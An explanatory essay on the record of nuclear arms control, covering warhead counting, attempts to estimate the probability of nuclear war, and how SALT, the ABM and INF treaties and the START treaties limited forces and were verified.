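# What the record of nuclear arms control implies about reducing catastrophic technology risk

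## What is nuclear arms control, and what was it meant to reduce?

Nuclear arms control is any agreed or reciprocal restraint on nuclear weapons, whether or not it reduces their number. Most has taken the form of treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, but a treaty is not essential. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without signing an agreement. Alongside arms control, governments pursue nonproliferation, which aims to keep more states or groups from getting nuclear weapons. They also use risk-reduction measures, such as hotlines and codes of conduct for warships, which lower the chance of an accident or misunderstanding without limiting any weapon.

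The term took on this meaning around 1960. Until then the debate had mostly been about disarmament, whose advocates tended to believe either that the superpowers would have to settle their quarrel before they could disarm, or that disarming would help to settle it. A group of American strategists argued instead that two governments can remain hostile and heavily armed and still share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants. On this view, arms control is part of defence policy, and each side has reason to care how safely the other has arranged its forces.

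### Warheads, delivery vehicles and the three ways of counting

A nuclear warhead is the explosive device, and a delivery vehicle is the missile or aircraft that carries it to its target. One missile may carry several warheads. The American submarine-launched Trident II, for example, can hold up to eight. Strategic weapons are long-range weapons for use against an enemy's homeland, while tactical weapons have a shorter range and are meant for use in battle. All nuclear weapons depend on fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, whose atoms can split in a chain reaction. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026) reports that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 565 tonnes of separated plutonium in 2025. About 1,100 tonnes of the uranium and 140 tonnes of the plutonium were in weapons or available for them.

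Published warhead figures for the same month can differ by a factor of three because they count different things. The total inventory covers all warheads in existence, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement. The military stockpile covers only those that the armed forces hold for possible use. Deployed warheads are the part of the stockpile that sits on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, estimate that in January 2026 the United States had 5,042 warheads in total, with 3,700 in the military stockpile and 1,770 of those deployed. Stockpiled warheads that are not deployed include some held in storage for existing missiles. The American land-based missile force, for example, has 800 warheads for 400 missiles. Each missile carries one warhead, and the other 400 are in storage and could be loaded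 by the air force later.

None of these counts measures destructive power, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026) warns beside its chart. Yields in the current American arsenal range from 0.3 kilotons, the lowest setting on one bomb, to 455 kilotons for a submarine warhead. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of roughly 15 kilotons.

### Three aims and one formula

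The standard statement of arms control's purpose comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. They wanted potential enemies to cooperate militarily to make war less likely, make it less destructive if it came, and reduce the political and economic cost of preparing for it. Schelling had already proposed cooperation toward the first two aims, including limiting a war's "scope and violence", in a 1960 essay that the journal *Daedalus* later reprinted (Schelling 2005). These aims do not require fewer weapons. A change that made both sides' missiles harder to destroy in a surprise attack could count as arms control even if it added to the arsenals.

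The aims of making war less likely and less destructive combine into a simple formula:

**expected harm = probability of nuclear war × severity**

Probability here means the chance of nuclear war over a fixed period, such as a year. Severity means the harm such a war would do, for instance in deaths. Because a nuclear war could be anything from a single detonation to a full exchange between superpowers, severity is an average over the possible wars, weighted by how likely each one is.

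Suppose, purely for illustration, that the probability is 1 percent a year and the severity is 100 million deaths. Expected harm is then one million deaths a year. Halving the probability brings it down to 500,000, and so does halving the severity. The two can also move in opposite directions. A treaty that halved the severity but tripled the probability would raise expected harm to 1.5 million deaths a year, although the arsenals would look less dangerous on paper. In general, a measure lowers expected harm only if

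**(new probability ÷ old probability) × (new severity ÷ old severity) < 1**

so a fall in one term is good news only as long as the other does not rise by enough to cancel it.

The formula does not include the cost of preparing for war. An agreement may save a great deal of money without changing the probability or severity of war, and it would still achieve one of Schelling and Halperin's aims.

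### The main agreements

The table lists the agreements that come up most often in the rest of the story, in order of date.

| Agreement | Date | Parties | What it covers | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline agreement | 1963 | US, Soviet Union | A direct communications link between the two leaderships; no limit on weapons | Still in place |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | US, Soviet Union and UK at first; now more than 120 states | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water | In force |
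| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1968 | Nearly all states; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 | Spread of nuclear weapons beyond the five states that had tested them before 1967 | In force |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | US, Soviet Union | Launchers for long-range missiles on land and at sea | Expired in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | US, Soviet Union | Defences against long-range missiles | Ended in 2002, after US withdrawal |
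| Incidents at Sea Agreement | 1972 | US, Soviet Union | Dangerous manoeuvres by warships and military aircraft; no limit on weapons | In force |
| SALT II | 1979 | US, Soviet Union | Strategic delivery vehicles, with a lower cap on missiles carrying several warheads | Never entered into force |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | US, Soviet Union | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Ended in 2019, after US withdrawal |
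| START I | 1991 | US, Soviet Union; later Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine | Strategic delivery vehicles and their warheads | Expired in 2009 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) | 1996 | More than 180 signatories | All nuclear explosions | Not in force; the US and China, among others, have not ratified it |
| New START | 2010 | US, Russia | Deployed strategic warheads (1,550) and strategic delivery vehicles (700 deployed, 800 in all) | Expired in February 2026 |

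The New START limits cited here are from the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. Independent estimates put both countries' deployed warheads above the 1,550 limit even while the treaty was in force. This is because the treaty counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, whereas analysts count all the bombs and cruise missiles stored at the bomber bases.

These agreements affect different terms of the formula. The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement can affect only the probability of war, or the chance of stopping one early. A cap on warheads most clearly affects severity, though the negotiators usually hoped it would also make war less likely. The Partial Test Ban also dealt with radioactive fallout from the tests, which caused harm even without a war.

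As of 2026, every agreement in the table that limited the number of American and Soviet or Russian missiles or warheads has lapsed or never took effect. Those still in force cover testing, the spread of weapons to other states, and communication and conduct.

No arms control treaty has ever limited the total inventory of nuclear warheads, the number most often quoted as a measure of arms control. Kristensen and Norris (2013) point out in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that arms control agreements have traditionally not required states to destroy warheads, and have left out tactical weapons and warheads in storage.

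### The warhead count from 1945 to 2026

The United States had two warheads at the end of 1945. The country figures in the Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles* add up to about 2,600 worldwide in 1955, 37,600 in 1965, 47,600 in 1975 and 62,900 in 1985. The American build-up came first, from about 2,400 warheads in 1955 to 31,000 in 1965. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to a Defense Department statement reproduced in the online compilation *Number of Nuclear Warheads*, and had fallen to 22,217 by late 1989. Most of the Soviet build-up came later, from about 6,100 warheads in 1965 to 38,600 in 1985, so the world total kept rising for almost two decades after the American stockpile began to shrink.

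The Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world total of nuclear warheads peaked at approximately 70,300 in 1986. Other sources give lower peaks, often because they exclude retired warheads. For example, the historical chart in Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) leaves out 4,277 retired Soviet warheads for 1986 alone.

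By January 2026 the total had fallen to 12,187, a drop of about 83 percent. Kristensen and colleagues stress that most of the drop took place in the 1990s, and the pace has slowed a good deal since. Stockpiles followed the same pattern, falling from about 30,100 in 1995 to 16,400 in 2005, 10,200 in 2015 and 9,400 in 2020.

Kristensen and Korda place 9,745 of the 12,187 warheads in military stockpiles. About 4,012 of those were deployed, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on high alert on ballistic missiles. Russia (5,420) and the United States (5,042) hold almost 86 percent of all 12,187 warheads. China has 620, France 370, the United Kingdom 225, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea about 60.

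All of these are estimates, and some are more reliable than others. The US estimate has little room for error because the government has declared its stockpile in some years, most recently 3,748 warheads as of September 2023. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. In March 2026, US Strategic Command put the Russian arsenal at approximately 4,600 warheads, giving outside analysts a rare figure to compare with their own. This was the first such American disclosure in more than three decades, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Kristensen and Korda think the true figure is somewhat lower, perhaps 4,400. Analysts also have less information than before, because the expiry of New START ended the treaty declarations they used to estimate deployed forces, and Britain and France have stopped publishing the size of their arsenals.

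### Why the total falls while the stockpile grows

Between January 2025 and January 2026 the total inventory fell by 54 warheads, and the military stockpile rose by 131. The two movements are compatible because a warhead leaves service long before it ceases to exist. It enters the stockpile when a factory completes it, moves to the retired category when the armed forces give it up, and drops out of the total only when technicians take it apart. In any year, then:

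**change in stockpile = warheads built − warheads retired**

**change in total = warheads built − warheads dismantled**

The total number of warheads can keep falling for years while stockpiles grow, as long as there are retired warheads left to dismantle. That backlog mostly dates from the 1990s, when the United States and Russia retired warheads faster than they could dismantle them. By the Brookings figures, the number of retired Russian warheads rose from 3,183 in 1989 to 12,278 in 1996.

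| Estimated warheads | January 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 3,912 | 4,012 | +100 |
| In storage | 5,702 | 5,733 | +31 |
| **Military stockpile** | **9,614** | **9,745** | **+131** |
| Retired | 2,627 | 2,442 | −185 |
| **Total inventory** | **12,241** | **12,187** | **−54** |

Not all of the rise of 131 represents new weapons. Russia accounts for 91 of it, and Kristensen and Korda attribute that increase largely to their own reassessment of how many warheads belong to tactical forces. China added about 20, India 10 and North Korea 10. The count of retired warheads includes a similar adjustment. American and Russian retired warheads fell by a combined 265, but the 2026 table also includes 80 retired French warheads that the 2025 table did not. Kristensen and colleagues explain that these are older submarine warheads, the last of which France probably removed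 from its boats in late 2023, and assume they are still waiting for dismantlement. If both adjustments were pure bookkeeping, the stockpile would have grown by about 40 over the year and the total would have fallen by about 225. Both trends would keep the same direction, but the growth in usable weapons would be much slower.

Dismantling warheads is also, by itself, a poor sign of restraint. Kristensen and Norris estimate that the world has built more than 125,000 warheads since 1945, about 97 percent of them American, Soviet or Russian. The United States had dismantled almost 59,000 of its own by 2013, but only about 13,000 of those after 1990. It dismantled the rest during the Cold War, many of them as newer designs replaced older ones. Dismantling a warhead does not destroy the material inside it, and roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from American warheads remain in storage at the Pantex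 plant in Texas.

The total may soon stop falling. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that dismantlement is slowing and deployment of new weapons is accelerating, and forecasts that the world inventory will start growing again in the coming years. Even if the United States and Russia kept up last year's rate of about 265 warheads, they would run out of retired warheads to dismantle in roughly nine years. After that, the total could fall only if governments retired more of the weapons they now keep for use.

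## How could anyone tell whether arms control lowered the risk of nuclear war?

Analysts can estimate the number of warheads, but they have no comparable way to measure the probability of nuclear war, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. A medical researcher can test whether a drug prevents heart attacks by giving it to some patients, withholding it from others, and counting the heart attacks in each group. To judge the effect of arms control, analysts would have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the treaties, and they cannot observe a Cold War in which the superpowers never signed SALT or the INF Treaty.

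Governments also choose which treaties to sign, and when. If they mostly agree to limits when relations are already improving, years with many treaties will be safer than years with few, even if the treaties do nothing. Agreements can also look harmful when they follow a crisis. The 1963 hotline agreement came after the Cuban missile crisis, so a naive comparison might associate hotlines with danger.

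### What 35 quiet years can show

Suppose that the probability of nuclear war was 1 percent a year until 1991, the year of START I and of the Soviet collapse. On one hypothesis it then stayed at 1 percent, and on the other it halved to 0.5 percent. If each year is an independent draw, the chance of 35 years without a nuclear war is:

**no change: 0.99³⁵ ≈ 70 percent**

**risk halved: 0.995³⁵ ≈ 84 percent**

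The quiet years therefore favour the second hypothesis by a factor of 84 ÷ 70, or about 1.2. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put the second at about 54 percent. The years before 1991 don't favour either hypothesis, since they are equally probable under both. It would take about 460 quiet years for the evidence to favour a halving by ten to one.

Other changes in risk are just as hard to detect. If the risk had vanished completely in 1991, 35 quiet years would be only 1.4 times as likely as if it had not changed. If it had doubled to 2 percent a year, the chance of 35 quiet years would still have been about 49 percent. The record is therefore compatible with arms control having helped a great deal, done nothing, or failed to stop a serious rise in risk. Yet these differences matter greatly over time. Over a century, a yearly risk of 1 percent adds up to a 63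 percent chance of at least one nuclear war, and a yearly risk of 0.5 percent to 39 percent.

A long period without nuclear war is evidence against very high estimates of the risk. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, calculate that 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia would justify rejecting, with 95 percent confidence, a yearly probability above 8 percent. The same calculation for the 80 years since 1945 gives an upper limit of about 3.7 percent, assuming that the risk was constant.

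The risk of nuclear war surely was not constant, since tension between nuclear-armed states rises and falls. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes a harder problem. A large enough nuclear war would have left few people, or none, to study the record. Anyone able to estimate the risk is therefore bound to look back on a history without such a war, and the true risk may have been higher than that history suggests.

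### Near misses

Nuclear wars are too rare to show whether an agreement made them less likely, but false alarms and crises are more common. Baum and colleagues compiled 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war. A drop in the frequency of such incidents after an agreement would be some evidence that it lowered the risk.

It is hard to judge how close each near miss came to nuclear war. A 2014 study found that many incidents came quite close, while the French analyst Bruno Tertrais concluded in 2017 that none had since the Second World War. Baum and colleagues contrast the two views but do not try to settle the matter. Secrecy also distorts the count of incidents. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attack, has chosen not to publish its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, so the public record could show fewer alarms after that date even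 if the true number had risen.

People's counts of near misses also vary with their views on deterrence. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report a 1997 survey that asked 34 forecasters how often the superpowers had come very close to nuclear war and how robust they thought nuclear deterrence was. Forecasters who thought deterrence was more robust saw fewer close calls, with a correlation of −0.79. They may have based their views on the history or interpreted the history to fit their views, but either way a count of near misses is not a neutral measurement.

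### Fault trees

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants face a similar shortage of disasters. They use fault trees, which break a rare accident into a sequence of steps, some of them common enough to observe. Martin Hellman's 2008 model of a superpower crisis, which Baum and colleagues explain, has the simplest form:

**yearly rate of full-scale war = triggering events per year × chance that one becomes a crisis × chance that the crisis leads to nuclear use × chance that this use becomes full-scale war**

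Hellman counted three triggering events in about 50 years, or 0.06 a year. One of the three, the Cuban missile crisis, became a major crisis, so he put the second term at 0.33. There are no data for the last two terms because those steps have never happened, so he let each range from 0.1 to 0.5. Multiplying the four terms gives a yearly rate between 0.02 and 0.5 percent, a 25-fold range that comes entirely from the last two terms.

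Barrett and colleagues applied the method in more detail to inadvertent war, in which one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. Their tree follows American procedure. When one sensor system picks up a possible missile, officers hold a first conference. If a second system confirms it, they hold a second conference, and if confidence is high, a third brings in the president. Between 1977 and 1983, the United States held between 43 and 255 first conferences a year and either zero or two second conferences. It is not known to have ever held a third. The model draws 10,000 sets of values for its uncertain inputs and calculates the yearly probability of war for each.

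If leaders might launch on a false alarm even when relations are calm, the median estimate of the risk is 0.9 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval from 0.02 to 7 percent. If they would do so only in a crisis, the median is 0.3 percent, with an interval from 0.001 to 5 percent.

These intervals are so wide largely because the model requires probabilities for decisions that leaders have hardly ever faced. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one alarm, in Russia in 1995, that led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. For events with no recorded failures, they start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on the available cases. With a single harmless case, this rule gives an average failure probability of one in three, which reflects the starting assumption far more than the evidence. Oddly, assuming fewer false alarms also raises the estimated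 chance that each one reaches the president, because there are fewer harmless alarms to update on.

Fault trees are more useful for comparing remedies. In the 0.9 percent case, the median falls to 0.3 percent if both countries credibly keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which gives leaders more time to identify a false alarm. It falls to 0.5 percent if both take their forces off high alert half the time, though that result largely follows from the model's assumption that a country never launches while its forces are off alert. The tree does not include the number of warheads, so it cannot be used to evaluate the treaties that limited them.

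Baum and colleagues later extended the approach to 14 scenarios, including deliberate first strikes, but declined to give a probability because they thought it would require too much guesswork. Governments do not seem to have done better. The research organisation RAND found that the United States did not appear to have a method it used consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, risk assessments in arms control rely mostly on intuition and experience.

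### Asking experts

Surveys make that intuition explicit. Tetlock and colleagues collected long-range forecasts in 1988 and 1997, but the first round had only 13 participants and covered only the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1997 they also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The average answers were:

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Other forecasters |
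|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat in the following 25 years, so the specialists scored better. But the specialists' average forecast implied an 89 percent chance of that outcome and the others' implied 82 percent, a ratio of less than 1.1. The scale was also crude, with steps of ten percentage points, so a forecaster who thought an outcome had a 3 percent chance had to write zero.

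The specialists' forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons were easier to judge because some of the events happened. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea first tested one in 2006. When specialists gave a country a better than even chance of becoming a declared nuclear power, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the other forecasters. This is decent evidence of expertise about proliferation, but it does not establish any skill at forecasting nuclear war. In the same survey, forecasts of proliferation and forecasts of nuclear war were almost uncorrelated.

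In 2005 the US senator Richard Lugar surveyed national security experts about the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The most common answer was around 5 percent, judging by how Barrett and colleagues use the results. They suspect that the survey's design pushed estimates above what respondents believed. Of the respondents, 79 percent expected the attacker to be a terrorist group, and limits on missiles do little to reduce that danger.

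The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022, two years before its dedicated survey on nuclear risk. Participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 4 percent among 88 superforecasters, who have strong records in earlier forecasting contests, and 8 percent among 13 nuclear experts. One team noted that the choice of base rate could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. Some forecasters started from the bombings of 1945 and others from zero.

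All these questions are about the level of risk, not how much a treaty changed it. An expert who believes arms control prevented a war could therefore give the same answer as one who believes it made no difference.

### Carnegie's escalation exercise

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) tested whether experts would agree more if they considered specific crises. The researchers held three workshops in 2024, on conflict between the United States and each of North Korea, Russia and China. The 36 participants included nuclear policy experts, country specialists and professional forecasters. In each workshop, they considered four imaginary crises set in 2029, each starting with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance of moving from each stage to the next: 100 further deaths, an alert of the adversary's nuclear forces, nuclear use by the adversary in the region,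 nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear attack on an American state. They could also add routes that skipped stages.

In one China scenario, participants' highest estimate of the chance of an attack on an American state was about 9 percent, and the lowest was about twenty orders of magnitude smaller. The estimates varied so much that the researchers could not tell whether crises with one country were more dangerous than crises with another. Participants also tended to think that one route to all-out war was much more likely than the rest, and on average gave it 70 to 75 percent of the risk. But they disagreed about which route that was, and in every scenario their choices were split among at least five.

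Some of the spread in estimates comes from multiplying probabilities. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10 percent chance arrives at 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each step a 1 percent chance arrives at 1 in 10 billion. The Carnegie Endowment researchers acknowledge that some participants struggled with conditional probabilities, and they regret using a different country at each workshop, but they attribute the spread mainly to real disagreement about how wars escalate. That seems right, because estimates still differed by many orders of magnitude after the researchers excluded the top and bottom 15 percent. Skilled forecasters have also disagreed widely. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in London over the following month, and the highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

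Halving the risk of war would be a small change compared with such a range. But the previous section's test for whether a measure lowers expected harm needs only the ratio of the new probability to the old, and experts who disagree about the level may still agree about the ratio. The workshops gave this idea some support. At all three, participants' estimates produced fairly similar rankings of the steps where a small reduction in probability would most lower the chance of all-out war, with steps after the first nuclear use near the top. However, participants often could not name a practical way to make those steps less likely. The researchers saw more promise in preventing early nuclear alerts. The estimates implied that if an adversary alerted its nuclear forces, there was a 40 to 45 percent chance it would do so before another 100 people had died.

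### Evidence from other treaties

Another approach is to ask whether treaties in general work. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined 224 quantitative studies, with a meta-analysis of the 82 stronger ones. It found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that enforcement mechanisms could make treaties in other fields more effective.

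This is a reason to doubt that signing a treaty changes behaviour by itself, but it applies poorly to nuclear arms control. Trade treaties have many members, and governments publish trade figures every year, so researchers can compare countries inside and outside an agreement, whereas SALT had only two parties. None of the 224 studies can have measured an effect on how often nuclear-armed states fight a nuclear war with each other, because they never have. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, with nearly 200 members, suits this kind of research better, although it is still a problem that states choose whether to join.

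### A ladder of outcomes

Analysts can't measure the probability of nuclear war, but they can examine how each agreement changed things they can observe, and then ask how much those things affect the risk of war. These outcomes can be ranked roughly from most to least observable.

| Outcome | How analysts observe it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive fallout from tests | Direct measurement in air, soil and food | Says little about the chance of war |
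| Warheads destroyed | Government declarations and outside estimates | States may be replacing old weapons with better ones |
| Number of nuclear-armed states | Test explosions, inspections and intelligence | Nobody can see which other states would have built the bomb |
| Dangerous incidents | Military records, news reports and memoirs | Secrecy, and disputes over how close each came to war |
| Probability of nuclear war | No direct observation; models and expert judgment only | Estimates can differ by orders of magnitude |

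The fall in warheads since 1986 is well documented, but its cause is uncertain because the treaties coincided with the end of the Cold War, and either could have caused it. Even if the treaties did, they may not have made war less likely. Destroying warheads lowers the risk of war only through some mechanism, such as weakening the incentive to strike first in a crisis, and counting warheads cannot show whether that happened.

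## What did SALT, INF and START limit, and how was compliance checked?

American and Soviet negotiators could only limit what each government could count in the other's arsenal. In 1972 that meant missile silos and submarines, which satellites could photograph. Counting the warheads on a missile takes inspectors, and neither government let the other's inspectors into its nuclear missile bases until 1988. The treaties therefore limited launchers first and warheads much later, and they never limited some types of warheads.

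### SALT froze launchers while warheads multiplied

The SALT I Interim Agreement limited silos for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and launch tubes on submarines. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), available from the Federation of American Scientists, barred both governments from starting to build new silos after 1 July 1972. The United States kept its 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union its 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Submarine tubes could increase from 656 to 710 on the American side and from 740 to 950 on the Soviet side, but only if each extra tube replaced an older launcher.

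The agreement left out bombers and mobile land-based missiles. The Soviet delegation argued that a freeze should not apply to mobile missiles because neither side had any (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union was deploying them.

Both ceilings were higher for the Soviet Union. The United States could accept this partly because it was ahead in multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which the agreement did not limit. MIRVs let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. An American briefing paper, *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), projected that they would take the Minuteman missile force from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100 with no new launchers. The new Minuteman III carried three warheads, so replacing the missiles in about half of the silos was enough to reach that total. The agreement expressly allowed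 this kind of modernisation, and a silo counted once however many warheads its missile carried.

The Soviet Union then fitted MIRVs too. The 1972 freeze held missile launchers at roughly 1,700 for the United States and 2,400 for the Soviet Union, but before START I took effect, each side had more than 10,000 warheads on its strategic missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). The world's total warhead inventory grew by about a third between 1975 and 1985, while both governments said they were observing the SALT ceilings.

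SALT II set an equal limit of 2,400 strategic delivery vehicles, this time including bombers, with a lower ceiling of 1,320 that covered missiles with MIRVs. The United States never ratified the treaty, but Presidents Carter and Reagan agreed to respect its limits as long as the Soviet Union did. The United States dropped that commitment in 1986 (Atomic Archive, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*).

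### Why the ABM Treaty limited defences

It may seem odd for two governments to agree not to defend themselves. The reasoning starts from how many warheads a government thinks it must be able to land on its enemy in order to deter an attack:

**warheads needed = warheads that must arrive ÷ share that gets through**

If a government needs 200 warheads to reach their targets and the enemy has no defences, 200 surviving warheads are enough. If the enemy builds a defence that stops half of them, the government needs 400. The enemy may respond with more interceptors, which would lead the government to add more warheads. MIRVs made this race worse because they were a cheap way to overwhelm a defence.

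The ABM Treaty was meant to stop the arms race by keeping missile defences small. It allowed each side two sites with 100 launchers each, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Even if every interceptor hit its target, a country with thousands of warheads could have overcome the defence with 100 extra ones.

The treaty also banned laying the groundwork for a nationwide missile defence. Large radars can detect incoming missiles and guide interceptors toward them, so the treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country and face outward. There, they could warn of an attack but could not track missiles flying over the interior.

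It is uncertain how much this restrained either government. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) points out that both already doubted that missile defence was worth its cost. The Soviet Union had cut back its programme in the late 1960s, and the US Senate had nearly voted to stop funding the American one.

### INF banned a whole class of missile

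The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them. The treaty did not require either side to destroy the nuclear devices, which could be removed before a missile was destroyed.

A complete ban is easier to check than a ceiling. To prove that a country has exceeded a ceiling of 500 missiles, inspectors have to account for 501, but under a ban, finding one is enough. However, the INF Treaty did not ban missiles of the same range launched from ships or aircraft, and a cruise missile designed for a ship can look much like one designed for a truck. This gap mattered in the dispute over the 9M729.

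### From attributed warheads to actual ones

START I was the first treaty to cap strategic warheads, at 6,000 on no more than 1,600 delivery vehicles. The two governments calculated their warhead totals from the number of launchers instead of counting the warheads themselves. They multiplied the launchers by the number of warheads assigned to each type of missile or bomber, usually the most that the missile had carried in a test.

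START I's counting rules could overstate the size of a nuclear force. In the 2000s the United States converted four submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles but left their missile compartments in place. The treaty still counted each submarine as having 24 missiles with eight warheads apiece, so the four added 768 warheads to the American total even though they carried no nuclear warheads.

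The rules for bombers usually had the opposite effect. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles. An American bomber with such cruise missiles counted as ten, although it could carry 20. Negotiators were lenient because bombers take hours to reach their targets and are poorly suited to a surprise attack. They were stricter on heavy ICBMs, the missiles that most worried the United States, and set a separate limit of 1,540 warheads on them, half of what the Soviet Union had deployed.

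START II, signed in 1993, would have cut strategic warheads to around 3,000 on each side and banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. Both countries ratified it but never put it into effect, as Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2026) explains.

The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002 (SORT, or the Moscow Treaty) was much looser. It required each side to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on 31 December 2012, but did not define a deployed warhead. The United States counted bombs and cruise missiles stored near its bombers, but Russia did not. The limit applied only on that day, and New START replaced the treaty almost two years earlier, so neither country could ever comply with the limit or violate it.

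New START capped deployed warheads at 1,550 and deployed missiles and bombers at 700. Its third limit, of 800 launchers and bombers, included launchers without missiles, which made it harder to keep spares ready for a quick expansion. For missiles, the treaty counted the warheads actually on board. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on bombers from day to day, so inspectors would have found none to count, and the negotiators instead assigned each bomber a fixed count of one warhead.

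That choice left a large part of the American arsenal uncounted. The United States planned to keep up to 60 nuclear bombers under the treaty, and these would count as 60 warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) estimates that up to 800 weapons are available for American bombers.

To see how much the rules matter, suppose the United States has ten submarine missiles, each tested with eight warheads but carrying four. It also has ten bombers that can each carry 20 cruise missiles, with 100 cruise missiles stored at their base.

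| Treaty | Calculation | Official count |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I | 10 missile launchers | 10 launchers |
| SALT II | 10 missiles + 10 bombers | 20 delivery vehicles |
| START I | (10 × 8) + (10 × 10) | 180 warheads |
| SORT, American method | (10 × 4) + 100 | 140 warheads |
| SORT, Russian method | 10 × 4 | 40 warheads |
| New START | (10 × 4) + (10 × 1) | 50 warheads |

A government could therefore report a fall from 180 warheads under START I to 50 under New START without removing any. Real reductions also took place, but the limits of different treaties cannot be compared directly.

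### Following a missile from factory to scrapyard

The United States and the Soviet Union first verified compliance using national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. Both countries would have used these to spy on each other anyway. In SALT I, they promised not to interfere with each other's sensors or use deliberate concealment that would prevent the other side from checking compliance. Without that promise, a government could have jammed a sensor or put a roof over a construction site. The American delegation stressed that the rule applied to submarines in port, where a cover could hide new launch tubes.

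Sensors could also pick up telemetry, the data that a missile broadcasts during a test flight. The United States used these data to count how many times a missile manoeuvred to release a warhead, which helped it work out how many warheads to attribute to each type of missile. SALT II banned encrypting the data if that would impede verification, but let the country doing the test decide when it would. START I removed most of this discretion by banning encryption on almost all tests and requiring both sides to hand over tapes of the data.

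Mobile missiles were the hardest to count because they move and satellites cannot watch them all the time. START I set up a system for them that the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes as close to "cradle-to-grave" monitoring. It monitored a Soviet or Russian mobile missile as follows.

The missile left the factory at Votkinsk through a gate where American monitors worked all year round. The plant was fenced, and any vehicle large enough to carry a missile's first stage had to use that gate, which had scales and measuring equipment. Satellite images had never reliably shown which vehicles leaving such plants carried missiles. The missile's serial number, which the treaty called a unique identifier, went into a shared database that also recorded where each treaty-limited weapon was based.

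Russia had to notify the United States at least 24 hours before a mobile launcher left for another site with its missile, and again within 48 hours of its arrival. American inspectors could visit bases at short notice and compare serial numbers with the database. To retire a launcher, Russia had to cut the erecting mechanism in two and shorten the vehicle so that it could not carry a missile again.

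Cheating was still possible, but a country would have had to get a missile out of the factory unseen and then keep it away from every declared base, where an inspector might notice a serial number that did not belong. Maintaining such a missile or training a crew to use it would have been hard.

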